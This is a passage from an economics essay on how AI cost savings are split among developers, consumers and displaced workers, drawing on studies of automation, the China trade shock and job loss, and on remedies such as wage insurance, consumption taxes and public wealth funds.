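Developers can also keep their best models for themselves. Competition can't push down the price of a model that isn't for sale, and the model may help build the next one. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If such progress depends on having the best model, a lead of a few months could grow, though rivals have kept catching up so far.

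A developer with market power can also use its pricing to increase its profit. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), model a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they use AI and how much they lose from errors. The monopolist earns the most by offering a menu of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and a price per token, and charging heavier users higher markups.

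Suppose serving a million tokens costs $1. A small firm needs 10 million tokens and would pay up to $50 for them, while a large firm needs 1,000 million and would pay up to $8,000. At a single price of $5 per million, the seller makes a profit of $40 on the small firm and $4,000 on the large one. The seller then switches to two plans, one costing $50 and capped at 10 million tokens, the other charging a $6,900 fee plus $1 per million. The large firm now pays $7,900, and the profit on it rises to $6,900. Its price per token, excluding the fee, has fallen by 80%, but its total bill has risen by 58%. This works only if no competitor has an equally good model, because such a competitor would undercut the fee.

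Investors seem to expect rents. Before the share sale, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. At a required return of 8%, a company worth $1.8 trillion has to earn about $144 billion a year in the long run, about twice Anthropic's current annualized revenue. Profits that large would not last in a commodity market. Investors can be wrong, though, and AI share prices have swung sharply this year.

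### What would show which forecast is right

The best test will come when chips stop being scarce. If token prices fall as much as serving costs do, and developers match each other's cuts, the commodity forecast is right. If chip rents fall but developers barely change their prices for models of the same ability, developers are keeping the saving. A falling average price per token would not show which is happening, because customers can switch to smaller models or pay more through fixed fees.

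The market share of open-weight models, about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, is a second sign and is already available. If companies start to trust them with difficult work, their share should rise and their discount should shrink as closed models get cheaper. If their share stays at a quarter while they keep pace on tests, closed developers are selling something the tests don't measure.

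A measure of AI developers' profit should subtract the cost of training and cover several generations of models. The CMA's method for measuring cloud companies' profits would work for AI developers if it counted training as an investment and included the developers that failed. A return that stayed well above the 10–14% that cloud investors required for years would be evidence of rent. One good year would not be enough, since Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss in a single quarter.

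How customers react when a rival releases a better model also matters. If they leave within weeks, data and contracts are not keeping them. If they stay and pay more than the rival charges, developers have the kind of protection that has kept AWS's margins wide.

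## Whether cheaper goods can make up for a lost wage

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to make people richer by making things cheap. In a 2021 essay he imagined housing, education, food and clothing all halving in price every two years for decades. He reasoned that labour is the main cost at most stages of production, so machines that do the work would remove most of the cost. But he did not think lower prices would be enough by themselves. In the essay's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *Moore's Law for Everything*, he warned that most people will end up "worse off than they are today" unless public policy adapts.

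The price of AI has fallen much faster than the halving every two years that Altman imagined for other goods. He put the fall at about tenfold a year for a given level of ability (quoted in Willison, 2025). But households buy very little AI. They pay for rent, groceries, cars and insurance, and cheap AI helps them only as far as it lowers the cost of those things. People who keep their jobs gain from any price cut. For someone who loses a large part of their income, prices would have to fall across most of the household budget to make up for the loss.

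### How far a price cut stretches an income

Real income is money income divided by the price of what the household buys. For small changes,

change in real income ≈ change in money income − sum of (each price change × its share of the budget)

Suppose AI halves the price of goods that take 20% of a household's spending. The household's old basket now costs 10% less, so a worker whose pay has not changed is 11% better off. A worker who has lost 30% of their income is still 22% worse off, because 0.70/0.90 is 0.78.

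| Price of goods that take 20% of spending | Cost of the old basket | Real income after losing 30% of money income | Largest income loss the price cut could offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | −30% | 0% |
| Halved | 90 | −22% | 10% |
| Cut by 90% | 82 | −15% | 18% |
| Free | 80 | −12.5% | 20% |

Once the goods are free, the household still needs 80% of its old income to pay for everything else.

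The table assumes that people keep buying the same things, so it slightly understates the benefit of lower prices, since people buy more of whatever gets cheap. At the other extreme, suppose the household always spends 20% of its budget on the cheaper goods. Then a 99% price cut lowers its cost of living by 60% (0.01 to the power 0.2 is 0.40) and would make up for losing 60% of its income. But this assumes that a huge amount of extra software and entertainment can make up for a smaller home and less food. For a household that struggles to pay the rent, the table's fixed basket is the better guide.

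Halving a price is also difficult. Take a service for which wages make up 40% of the price. If AI does half of the work at a tenth of the cost, the seller saves 18% of the price. At a pass-through rate of 0.8, the price falls by about 14%. Altman's argument covers every stage of production, so suppliers' wage costs would eventually fall too, but several firms could each keep part of the saving before it reached consumers.

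Households may also never see lower price tags. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of about 2% a year, so if AI pulled the average price down, the Fed would lower interest rates until prices were rising again. Goods that AI makes cheaper to produce would then rise in price more slowly than other goods, while wages and profits grew faster in dollars. The gain would be the same size, but it would come as higher income, which people without a job or shares would not receive. A benefit tied to the price index would keep its buying power but not gain any.

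### What households spend their money on

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Healthcare, entertainment, clothing, education, and household furnishings and equipment together made up about 20% of that. So for AI to halve the price of a fifth of the basket, as in the example, it would have to halve prices in all five categories.

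Healthcare is the largest of them, and two thirds of household healthcare spending goes to insurance premiums. If AI halves the cost of a diagnosis, families gain only when hospitals charge insurers less and insurers then lower premiums.

Housing made up 33.9% of average spending, transport 16.5% and food 13.0%. Efficient Dollar's *The Bottom 40% of U.S. Households Spend More Than They Earn* breaks down the bureau's 2024 survey by income decile.

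| Share of spending, 2024 | Housing | Food | Transport | Healthcare | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | 42.0% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 8.7% | 81.2% |
| Third tenth | 39.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 80.3% |
| Fifth tenth | 36.3% | 13.7% | 17.9% | 8.4% | 76.3% |
| Seventh tenth | 34.3% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 8.5% | 73.1% |
| Richest tenth | 29.3% | 10.8% | 16.5% | 5.8% | 62.4% |

The poorest tenth is a bad proxy for people who lose their jobs to AI, because many of its members are retired. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Cost Burden Falls Significantly for Second-Lowest, but No Other, Income Group* reports that in 2023 about 40% of households in the poorest fifth consisted of a retired person with no other earner. Such households can spend more than they earn by drawing on savings, which is why food takes 33.0% of the poorest fifth's pre-tax income, according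 to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, but only about 16% of its spending.

A worker who loses a job is more likely to start near the middle of the income distribution. The average household in the fifth income decile had an income of $65,170 in 2024 and spent $62,880, including about $48,000 on the four necessities. Even if everything else became free, it would still need about 74% of its old income, so losing a third of that income would leave it about $4,500 short.

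Some of the "everything else" spending disappears when a wage is lost. Personal insurance and pensions took 8.3% of this household's spending, and nationally about two thirds of that category is Social Security deductions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025). So the household would get part of the saving in the example even without AI.

As goods get cheaper, they take up less of the budget, so the next price cut matters less. Furnishings and equipment fell from 4.0% of spending in 2021 to 3.1% in 2024, while shelter (rent, mortgage interest and other housing costs, excluding utilities) rose from 19.8% to 20.8%, according to Meyers, Paulin and Thiel. Part of that shift was probably the end of a burst of home improvement during the pandemic. The same thing has happened with television sets over a longer period. Households already spend so little on them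 that a further 95% fall in their price would do very little for anyone's standard of living.

### Inflation has been lower for richer households

Price cuts have not reached every income group equally. Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2018; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2019) compares American households' retail purchases using shop-scanner records from 2004 to 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the products the poorest fifth bought than for those the richest fifth bought. Counting the benefit of new products widened the gap to 0.88 points. Across everything households buy, the gap was 0.37 points a year, or about 4% over the eleven years.

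Jaravel's explanation is that rising incomes among richer households increased demand for the products they buy, so firms introduced more of those products, and the added competition kept prices down. Equitable Growth's *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality* gives craft beer as an example. New varieties appear constantly, which holds down the price of existing ones, while mass-produced beer faces steadier competition and its price rises faster.

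Official figures show the same pattern over a longer period. Between 2006 and 2023, prices rose 2.66% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.38% for the richest, a cumulative gap of almost 5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparison of R-CPI-I inflation rates by index population, 2006–23*. The gap was larger in the Bureau's index that allows for households switching to cheaper goods.

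If Jaravel is right about the cause, AI could widen the gap, because firms that use AI to design products would aim them at people with money to spend rather than at those who have lost their wages. But a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points a year takes decades to reduce a household's buying power as much as a layoff does in a month.

### Do firms that use AI charge less?

Very few studies have directly examined whether firms lower their prices after adopting AI. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s. These firms grew faster than others, mostly through new products rather than by doing the same work at lower cost. The data predate chatbots such as ChatGPT, which do a much wider range of office work.

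The best evidence on prices comes from older kinds of automation. Industrial robots lowered prices in the industries that used them, but French manufacturers that automated 10% more cut their prices by only about 0.5%. Theory predicts a small cut when only one firm's costs fall, as in the earlier Cournot example. A law firm that alone drafts contracts in half the time can keep charging its old fee, but once its competitors can do the same, clients will start asking for discounts.

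AI is now widespread enough that some industries should be getting close to that second stage. Software and customer service are among the heaviest users, so they are the places to look first. Meanwhile, AI has raised some consumer prices. A laptop costs more than it did a year ago because data centres have outbid computer makers for memory chips.

### When automation raises the average wage

Automation also changes the pay of people who still have work. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, gave the most general reason to expect that pay to rise. An invented product shows how their argument works. Making one unit takes 12 minutes of labour at $30 an hour ($6) and $4 of machine time. A new machine cuts the labour to 3 minutes ($1.50) and costs $7 a unit to use.

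| Method | Labour | Machines | Cost and price | Units that an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $6.00 | $4.00 | $10.00 | 3.00 |
| New | $1.50 | $7.00 | $8.50 | 3.53 |
| New, machines cost 20% more to use | $1.50 | $8.40 | $9.90 | 3.03 |
| New, machines cost 25% more to use | $1.50 | $8.75 | $10.25 | 2.93 |

Firms adopt the new machine only if it lowers their cost. If competition then pushes the price down to cost, an hour's wage buys more, here 18% more. Caselli and Manning prove a version of this for an economy with many kinds of workers, in which the average real wage rises in the long run as long as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Historically, machines have become cheaper.

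The result depends on sellers passing the full cost saving on to buyers. If the seller kept the price at $10, an hour's wage would still buy three units and the whole saving would be profit. Caselli and Manning also describe average wages, so a typist who loses her job may never earn her old wage again, even if pay rises for nurses and electricians. And they assume that investors will supply as many machines as firms want without asking for a higher return.

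*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops that last assumption. In its model, automation makes firms want more capital, and people save enough to provide it only if the return on wealth rises. Machines then cost more to use, as in the last two rows of the table. With a 20% increase, workers gain almost nothing. With a 25% increase, an hour's wage buys less than it did before the machine existed. Firms still use the machine, because the old method also needs capital and would now cost $11. The gain goes to people who own wealth. The effect on workers therefore depends a good deal on how readily people save more when returns rise, and economists have no agreed estimate of that.

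Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, focus more on the size of the saving. They call an innovation "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but lowers costs very little, as with self-checkout tills and automated customer service. The third row of the table would be an example if the machine were simply an unimpressive one that cost $8.40 a unit to use. Labour per unit falls by three quarters and the price by 1%. Sales would have to quadruple to keep everyone employed, which a 1% price cut will not achieve. Even with the better machine's 15% price cut, sales would quadruple only if the elasticity of demand were about 8.5.

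The workers who lose their jobs therefore need new kinds of work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of such work the reinstatement effect. For much of history it roughly offset the jobs lost, but it may be weakening. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement had intensified over four decades while the creation of new work had not always kept pace.

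Caselli and Manning's optimism and Acemoglu and Restrepo's worry are compatible. In the long run, cheaper production makes it worth building more machines, and the extra machines raise the value of the work people still do. But wages can fall in the years before that happens, and a worker of 55 may retire before seeing the benefit.

All of these models leave some work that only people can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, instead assumes that AI can do every job of economic value and that computing power keeps growing. Nobody would then pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If a chip that rents for $2 an hour could do an accountant's work at the same speed, the accountant could charge no more than $2 an hour.

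Whether the $2 means destitution depends on prices in the same economy. In Restrepo's model, an hour of work buys what the computing power needed to replace it could produce in other uses. If human skill takes a lot of computing power to copy, that could be more than an hour's wage buys now. The model does firmly predict that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of computing power and other assets, and most people's living standards would depend on whether they owned any.

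### Layoffs and lost demand

Workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms would automate to the point where they damage their own market, even if every one of them can see it coming. In their model an industry has N identical firms. Each decides what fraction of its jobs to hand to AI. Replacing a worker saves an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes some spending from the industry:

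ℓ = λ · (1 − η) · w

where w is the wage, λ the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product, and η the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. The firm that lays off the worker keeps all of s, but the lost spending is spread over all N firms, so it bears only ℓ/N. Each further job is harder to automate, at a rate k. The firm's best choice, whatever its rivals do, is to automate a fraction

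(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would take the whole of ℓ into account and choose (s − ℓ)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and 30% of lost wages are replaced. At a wage of $100 a day, s is $70 and ℓ is $35. The table adds an invented value of $100 for k and gives daily amounts per original job.

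| | Jobs automated | Fall in cost | Fall in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together, or a monopoly | 35% | $18.40 | $12.30 | +$6.10 |
| Five competing firms | 63% | $24.30 | $22.10 | +$2.20 |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | $24.50 | $24.50 | $0 |

With many competitors, firms automate twice as many jobs as they would if they acted together, and they gain nothing from it. As in the solar and television industries, competition forces firms to give up their savings, but here it also speeds up layoffs, because a firm that holds back loses the saving and still suffers most of the lost demand.

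The revenue column also shows the change in price, because each job in the model produces one unit before and after automation. When revenue per job falls by $22.10, so does the price. Five competing firms pass on about 90% of their saving to buyers. The basic model counts profits and wages in dollars but leaves out what buyers gain from paying less, so it makes the outcome look worse than it is.

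If the price started at $110, a $22 cut lowers it by 20%. Workers spend half their income on the product, so their cost of living falls by 10%. Those who kept their jobs are 11% better off, but those who were laid off have 30% of their old income and are 67% worse off, even after the price cut.

The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that output cannot grow, so cheaper production never leads to more sales. The second, made in the basic version, is that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent the money elsewhere, or built data centres with it, other industries would be hiring. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that letting owners spend some of their income in the industry, letting wages adjust or letting new firms enter reduces the problem without removing it. Because the model covers only one industry, it also leaves out the central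 bank, which could cut interest rates to support total spending. The model's explanation of why firms automate too much is therefore more convincing than its picture of an economy that runs out of customers.

The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the harm that automating it does to the other firms, which would be $28 a day in the five-firm example above. A universal basic income would raise the living standards of people without work, but in the model it would not change any firm's decision to automate.

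### What stays scarce

Even if AI makes most products cheap, firms pass the savings on, and investors don't ask for higher returns, some of the gain can still end up as rent for the owners of things that nobody can make more of. Caselli and Manning's result holds when labour is the only input in fixed supply, but the supply of land is fixed too.

Take a flat that rents for $1,500 a month, with $900 covering the cost of building and maintaining it and $600 going to the landowner. If robots halve the first part, the flat could rent for $1,050. But if the city does not allow more homes, the same number of tenants compete for the same number of flats, so the rent stays at $1,500 and the landowner's part rises from $600 to $1,050. This is the fixed-capacity case from earlier, with a pass-through rate of zero, except that the city's limit prevents the kind of new construction that would end a factory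 shortage.

Altman's 2021 essay describes robots building a house for little more than the cost of renting the robots, on land the owner already has. In his 2025 essay, the one Willison quotes, he wrote that the price of land might rise dramatically even as many goods became cheap. People whose pay or shares go up because of AI will spend some of the money on better-located homes, and someone who has lost a wage will have to bid against them.

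Homeowners are partly protected, since the land under their house gains value too. About 65% of American households own their home, but the poor are much less likely to. The poorest fifth spend a larger share of their budget on rent than the richest fifth, by 10.9 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Energy scarcity is less permanent. Data centres and households buy power from the same grid, and connecting a new power station can take years, so the owners of existing ones can collect a scarcity rent in the meantime. But solar panels are cheap and people can build more of them. Supplies of memory chips and most metals can also grow, because high prices eventually bring new factories and mines. High prices do not expand the supply of land in a particular city, places at a famous university or hours with a particular doctor in the same way. As other things get cheaper,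 these will probably take up a larger share of people's spending.

Housing scarcity depends partly on the law, because a city can allow taller buildings on the same land. If builders could add homes freely, competition would cut the rent in the example by 30%, to $1,050. Shelter took about 21.5% of the average household's spending in 2025, so a 30% cut in shelter costs nationwide would lower the cost of living by about 6.5%. Halving the price of healthcare, entertainment, clothing, education and furnishings would lower it by 10%.

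## What happened to workers displaced before, and what could replace their wages

Most people who lose a long-held job find another, but it usually pays less, and the gap can last for decades. When many Americans lost their jobs to cheap imports from China, shoppers gained more in total than those workers lost, but almost none of the gain went to the workers. AI could repeat that pattern on a larger scale, so much depends on whether governments can collect some of the savings and redistribute them.

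### What a lost job costs

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed 6,435 Pennsylvanians who had worked for the same employer for at least six years. They left between 1980 and 1986, when their firms had cut at least 30% of their jobs. The study used employers' tax reports to track each person's earnings from 1974 to 1986 and compared them with the earnings of workers who kept their jobs.

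The earnings that displaced workers lose include the raises they would have received had they kept their jobs. Workers who lost their jobs in late 1981 earned about $2,100 less in 1986 than in the late 1970s, while those who kept theirs earned about $3,100 more. The loss was therefore about $5,200 a year, of which about $3,100 was missed earnings growth.

Across the whole sample, earnings were 40% below the expected level in the first year and 27% below in the fifth, with little recovery after the third year. Manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry still earned 17% less than expected after five years, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Time out of work accounted for at most a quarter of the total loss, and lower pay in the new job accounted for the rest.

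Pennsylvania's steel towns were in deep trouble in those years, so the state may be an extreme case. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records for the whole country from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under with at least three years in the job, whose employers had at least 50 workers and cut at least 30% of them. They compared each man's earnings with those of similar men who stayed put, and added up the gap over 20 years:

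total loss = sum of (loss in year s) / 1.05^(s − 1), for s = 1 to 20

The average displaced man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his old pay, or 12% of what he would have earned over 20 years, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. To make up for that, cheaper goods would have had to cut his whole cost of living by about 12% for those 20 years.

| Unemployment rate when the job ended | Loss, in years of old pay |
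|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 |
| 5–5.9% | 1.6 |
| 6–6.9% | 1.6 |
| 7–7.9% | 2.1 |
| 8% or more | 2.8 |

If AI removes jobs gradually while other employers are hiring, each displaced worker should lose much less in wages than if many firms cut staff at once.

### When the cause was a machine

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job ads to measure how quickly each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, then matched this to a survey of people who had lost jobs. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most earnings, because they lacked the skills that new jobs in their old occupations required and moved to occupations that paid less.

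The 45% figure covers what happened after the job ended. It includes a bookkeeper whose firm went bankrupt if she then found that every bookkeeping vacancy required software she had never used.

Telephone operators are a cleaner case, since one machine did their whole job. Around 1920, "operator" was among the most common jobs for American women. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant phone company, installed dial equipment that let callers connect themselves. Because AT&T converted one city at a time, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. It also traces women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to follow those who changed their names when they married.

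After a city switched from manual telephone exchanges, the number of young operators fell by 50–80%. Ten years later, women over 25 who had been operators were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators in cities that had kept manual exchanges. Former operators of any age who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, because jobs for typists, secretaries and waitresses grew. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new kinds of work emerge to replace the old.

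The evidence for that recovery is limited because operators held only about 2% of young women's jobs, so a small fall in young women's overall employment would be hard to detect. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out a fall as large as the number of jobs the machines removed. Recovery also seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand. AI affects many occupations at once, so there may be fewer jobs like secretarial work for displaced workers to move into.

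*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linked the results to individual earnings records. Inventions that replaced workers' tasks lowered earnings for all kinds of workers. Inventions that made workers more productive raised total employment in their occupations, but older and better-paid workers still tended to lose earnings, probably because their experience was with earlier tools.

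### Imports from China

Trade with China is the best-documented case in which economists have measured both the lost jobs and the lower prices. Cheaper imports affect workers and shoppers in much the same way as cheaper machines. Imports from China surged after 2000, when the United States removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on its goods.

In *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Jaravel and Sager (2019) used the data behind official US price indexes to compare products more and less exposed to Chinese competition. When China's share of the US market for a product rose by 1 percentage point, its consumer price fell by 1.9%. Prices did not react in the same way in France, which did not make the same change in trade policy.

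Much of the price decline was in American-made goods. Wages and other production costs at American firms fell too little to explain it, so Jaravel and Sager conclude that the firms cut their markups to compete, which turned rents into lower prices. Prices fell most where a few American firms had dominated the market.

By 2007, lower prices were worth about $1,500 a year to the average household. For each job lost in the affected industries, consumers gained $411,464, with estimates from $288,147 to $477,555 depending on the method. The average job in those industries paid about $40,000 a year. A worker who lost one and suffered the average loss that Davis and von Wachter found would lose about $68,000, or a sixth of the consumers' gain per job.

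These figures are rough. An earlier version of the study, using different estimates of the job losses, put the gain at $101,250 per lost manufacturing job, and both versions leave out effects on the rest of the economy. The country's net gain was also smaller than the consumers' gain, because much of the price cut came out of American firms' profits and so moved money from shareholders to shoppers. But even the lowest figure is more than $68,000, so the winners could in principle have compensated the losers and still come out ahead.

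Displaced workers received very little of that compensation. A worker who lost a quarter of a $40,000 wage was $10,000 a year poorer, and lower prices made up $1,500 of that. Covering the full loss would have taken the entire gain of nearly seven average households.

The losses were also concentrated in particular places. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work, by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. The import surge levelled off around 2010, but exposed areas still had fewer jobs and lower incomes in 2019. Other local employers did not hire most of the workers who lost manufacturing jobs, so total employment fell too.

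Even when Autor and colleagues used high estimates of consumers' gains, average real income fell in a substantial share of commuting zones. These areas held 6.3% of the American population, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. The number of people who lost out is probably different, since some people in those areas did well and many laid-off workers lived in areas that gained on average.

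### When the saving was the worker's own rent

Workers' rents, like shareholders' rents, can turn into lower prices. A worker earns a rent when a job pays more than they could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or because the employer pays extra to keep staff. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms automate such jobs first because doing so saves them the most.

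Suppose two jobs need the same skill. One pays the going rate of $22 an hour and the other pays $32, and a machine could do either for $25 an hour. The firm automates only the $32 job, saving $7 an hour. The worker moves to a job at the going rate and loses $10 an hour. Even if competition makes the firm pass the whole $7 on to buyers, buyers and the worker together are $3 an hour worse off, because a machine costing $25 an hour has replaced labour worth $22 an hour elsewhere.

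Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, and that lost rents account for a fifth of that effect. They also estimate that firms' pursuit of these rents cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation over the period. The second estimate depends on how much of a wage is rent, which is hard to measure because unusually skilled workers also earn more than others in their group.

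Woodbury and two co-authors (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, studied people who lost their jobs in the 2007–2009 recession and found a smaller role for one kind of rent, the extra pay that some employers give to all their staff. It accounted for only 11% of the earnings losses. Most of the loss seemed to come from skills that were useful only in the old job, or from an unusually good match between the worker and the employer. But if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that automation displaces workers from well-paid jobs in a way that recessions do not, rents would make up a larger share of the losses from automation.

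### The evidence up to late 2026

American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The labour share was about 58% in 1970, so most of the decline came before AI could have had any effect.

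AI may have contributed to the latest drop in labour's share of income even if no worker has lost a job to it. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, which rises as companies buy many chips that wear out or go out of date within a few years. As depreciation's share grows, the share left for everything else, including pay, shrinks. Pay can also keep growing while its share falls. If total income grows 6% and pay grows 4%, a labour share of 51% drops to 50%.

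Call centres are a more direct test because answering customers' questions is now among companies' most common uses of AI. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

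Moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not change the world total, so offshoring cannot explain the whole fall. Better apps and websites might, since they also reduce the number of calls. The Philippines is still hiring. Its industry association says contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

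Young workers may feel the change first, because a firm can shrink its staff without layoffs by hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even within the same firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

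Comparing workers within a firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm, such as a bad year, but not those that affect beginners in particular jobs. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which would have hurt young programmers with or without AI.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records. It ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks alone, so neither this result nor the American one is strong evidence about the effects of AI in late 2026.

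Nobody can yet say how much of the fall in the labour share, or in call-centre jobs, is due to AI. Feigenbaum and Gross could isolate the effect of dial service because telephone exchanges switched to dial in different years. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, and the firms that adopted AI earliest differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

### Help for people who lose a job

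Unemployment benefits replace little of the losses described above, because most of them come after the worker has found a new job. In Pennsylvania, only a little over 40% of the workers collected any benefits around the time they left their jobs. Among those who collected for 26 weeks or more, the typical benefit was worth 77% of their later weekly pay, so paying it for longer would have left many of them with little reason to take a job.

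Jacobson and colleagues suggested paying people part of the gap between their old and new wages. For someone whose pay fell from $414 a week to $211, the medians for the same group, a subsidy of half the gap would add about $100 a week. The worker would get it only while employed.

Replacing displaced workers' lost wages through retraining would be expensive. In Pennsylvania, the long-term loss was roughly $6,000 a year per worker. Even at a very good return of 12% a year, raising a worker's pay by that much would take an investment of $50,000, including the wages given up while studying. Typical courses cost a few thousand dollars. If the next wave of AI can do the new job too, the investment is lost.

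Both kinds of help depend on jobs being available and on taxes on other people's wages to fund the help. Payroll taxes and personal income tax bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If the labour share keeps falling, the money has to come from taxes on non-wage income.

### Taxing the gains

A tax on pure rent does not harm production. In the earlier example of the flat, the city could tax away the extra $450 a month that the landowner gains from cheaper building, and the flat would still be there. A tax on the normal return to a factory, however, would lead investors to build fewer factories.

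AI's rents are awkward to tax. Most of the profit now goes to makers of chips and memory, and several of the largest are in Taiwan and South Korea. Britain, for example, cannot tax SK Hynix's record profit, though Korea can. OpenAI is losing money, so a profits tax on it would raise nothing now. Taxing memory makers could also prolong the memory shortage, because their profits are paying for new factories.

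A tax on tokens looks simpler, but companies that host open-weight models have little profit to give up and would pass nearly all of the tax on to AI users.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments should rely more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. These taxes raise money whether cost savings go to buyers or to owners, provided that the owners spend theirs in the country. Suppose a government taxes spending at 10% and gives every household $13,000 a year. A household that spends $60,000 pays $6,000 and ends up $7,000 ahead, while one that spends $200,000 pays $20,000 and ends up $7,000 behind. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to stop being enough only if AI systems themselves come to own and use a large part of the economy's resources, in which case governments would have to tax those systems directly.

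Rent dissipation is another argument for taxing automation itself. In the example of the $32 job, a tax of $10 an hour on the machine, equal to the worker's rent, would prevent a switch that leaves buyers and workers, taken together, worse off. But tax officials cannot see which part of a wage is rent, and the same tax on a machine that would be a net benefit would keep prices high.

### Owning a share

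The remaining option is for people to own the companies and assets that earn the profits. They can own shares wherever in the supply chain the profit ends up, and a fund that holds companies from many countries can own part of SK Hynix without needing Korea's permission to tax it. The richest tenth of American households now hold almost nine tenths of all shares owned by American households, so most people who lose a wage would get very little this way.

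Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the state-owned Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests around the world and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

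The dividends are small next to a wage. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, so a family of four received $4,000, less than half of the $10,000 a worker loses when a $40,000 wage falls by a quarter. A fund that spent 4% of its value each year would need about $80 trillion to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, more than the whole American stock market was worth at the end of 2025.

Altman's 2021 essay proposed a way to build such a fund. Each year, large companies would contribute 2.5% of their market value in new shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and the proceeds would be divided equally among all adults. He estimated that each adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. The land tax is close to a tax on rent, but the company tax is not, because it takes the same 2.5% from a firm that earns only a normal return as from a monopoly. Firms might also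 respond to it by moving or staying small.

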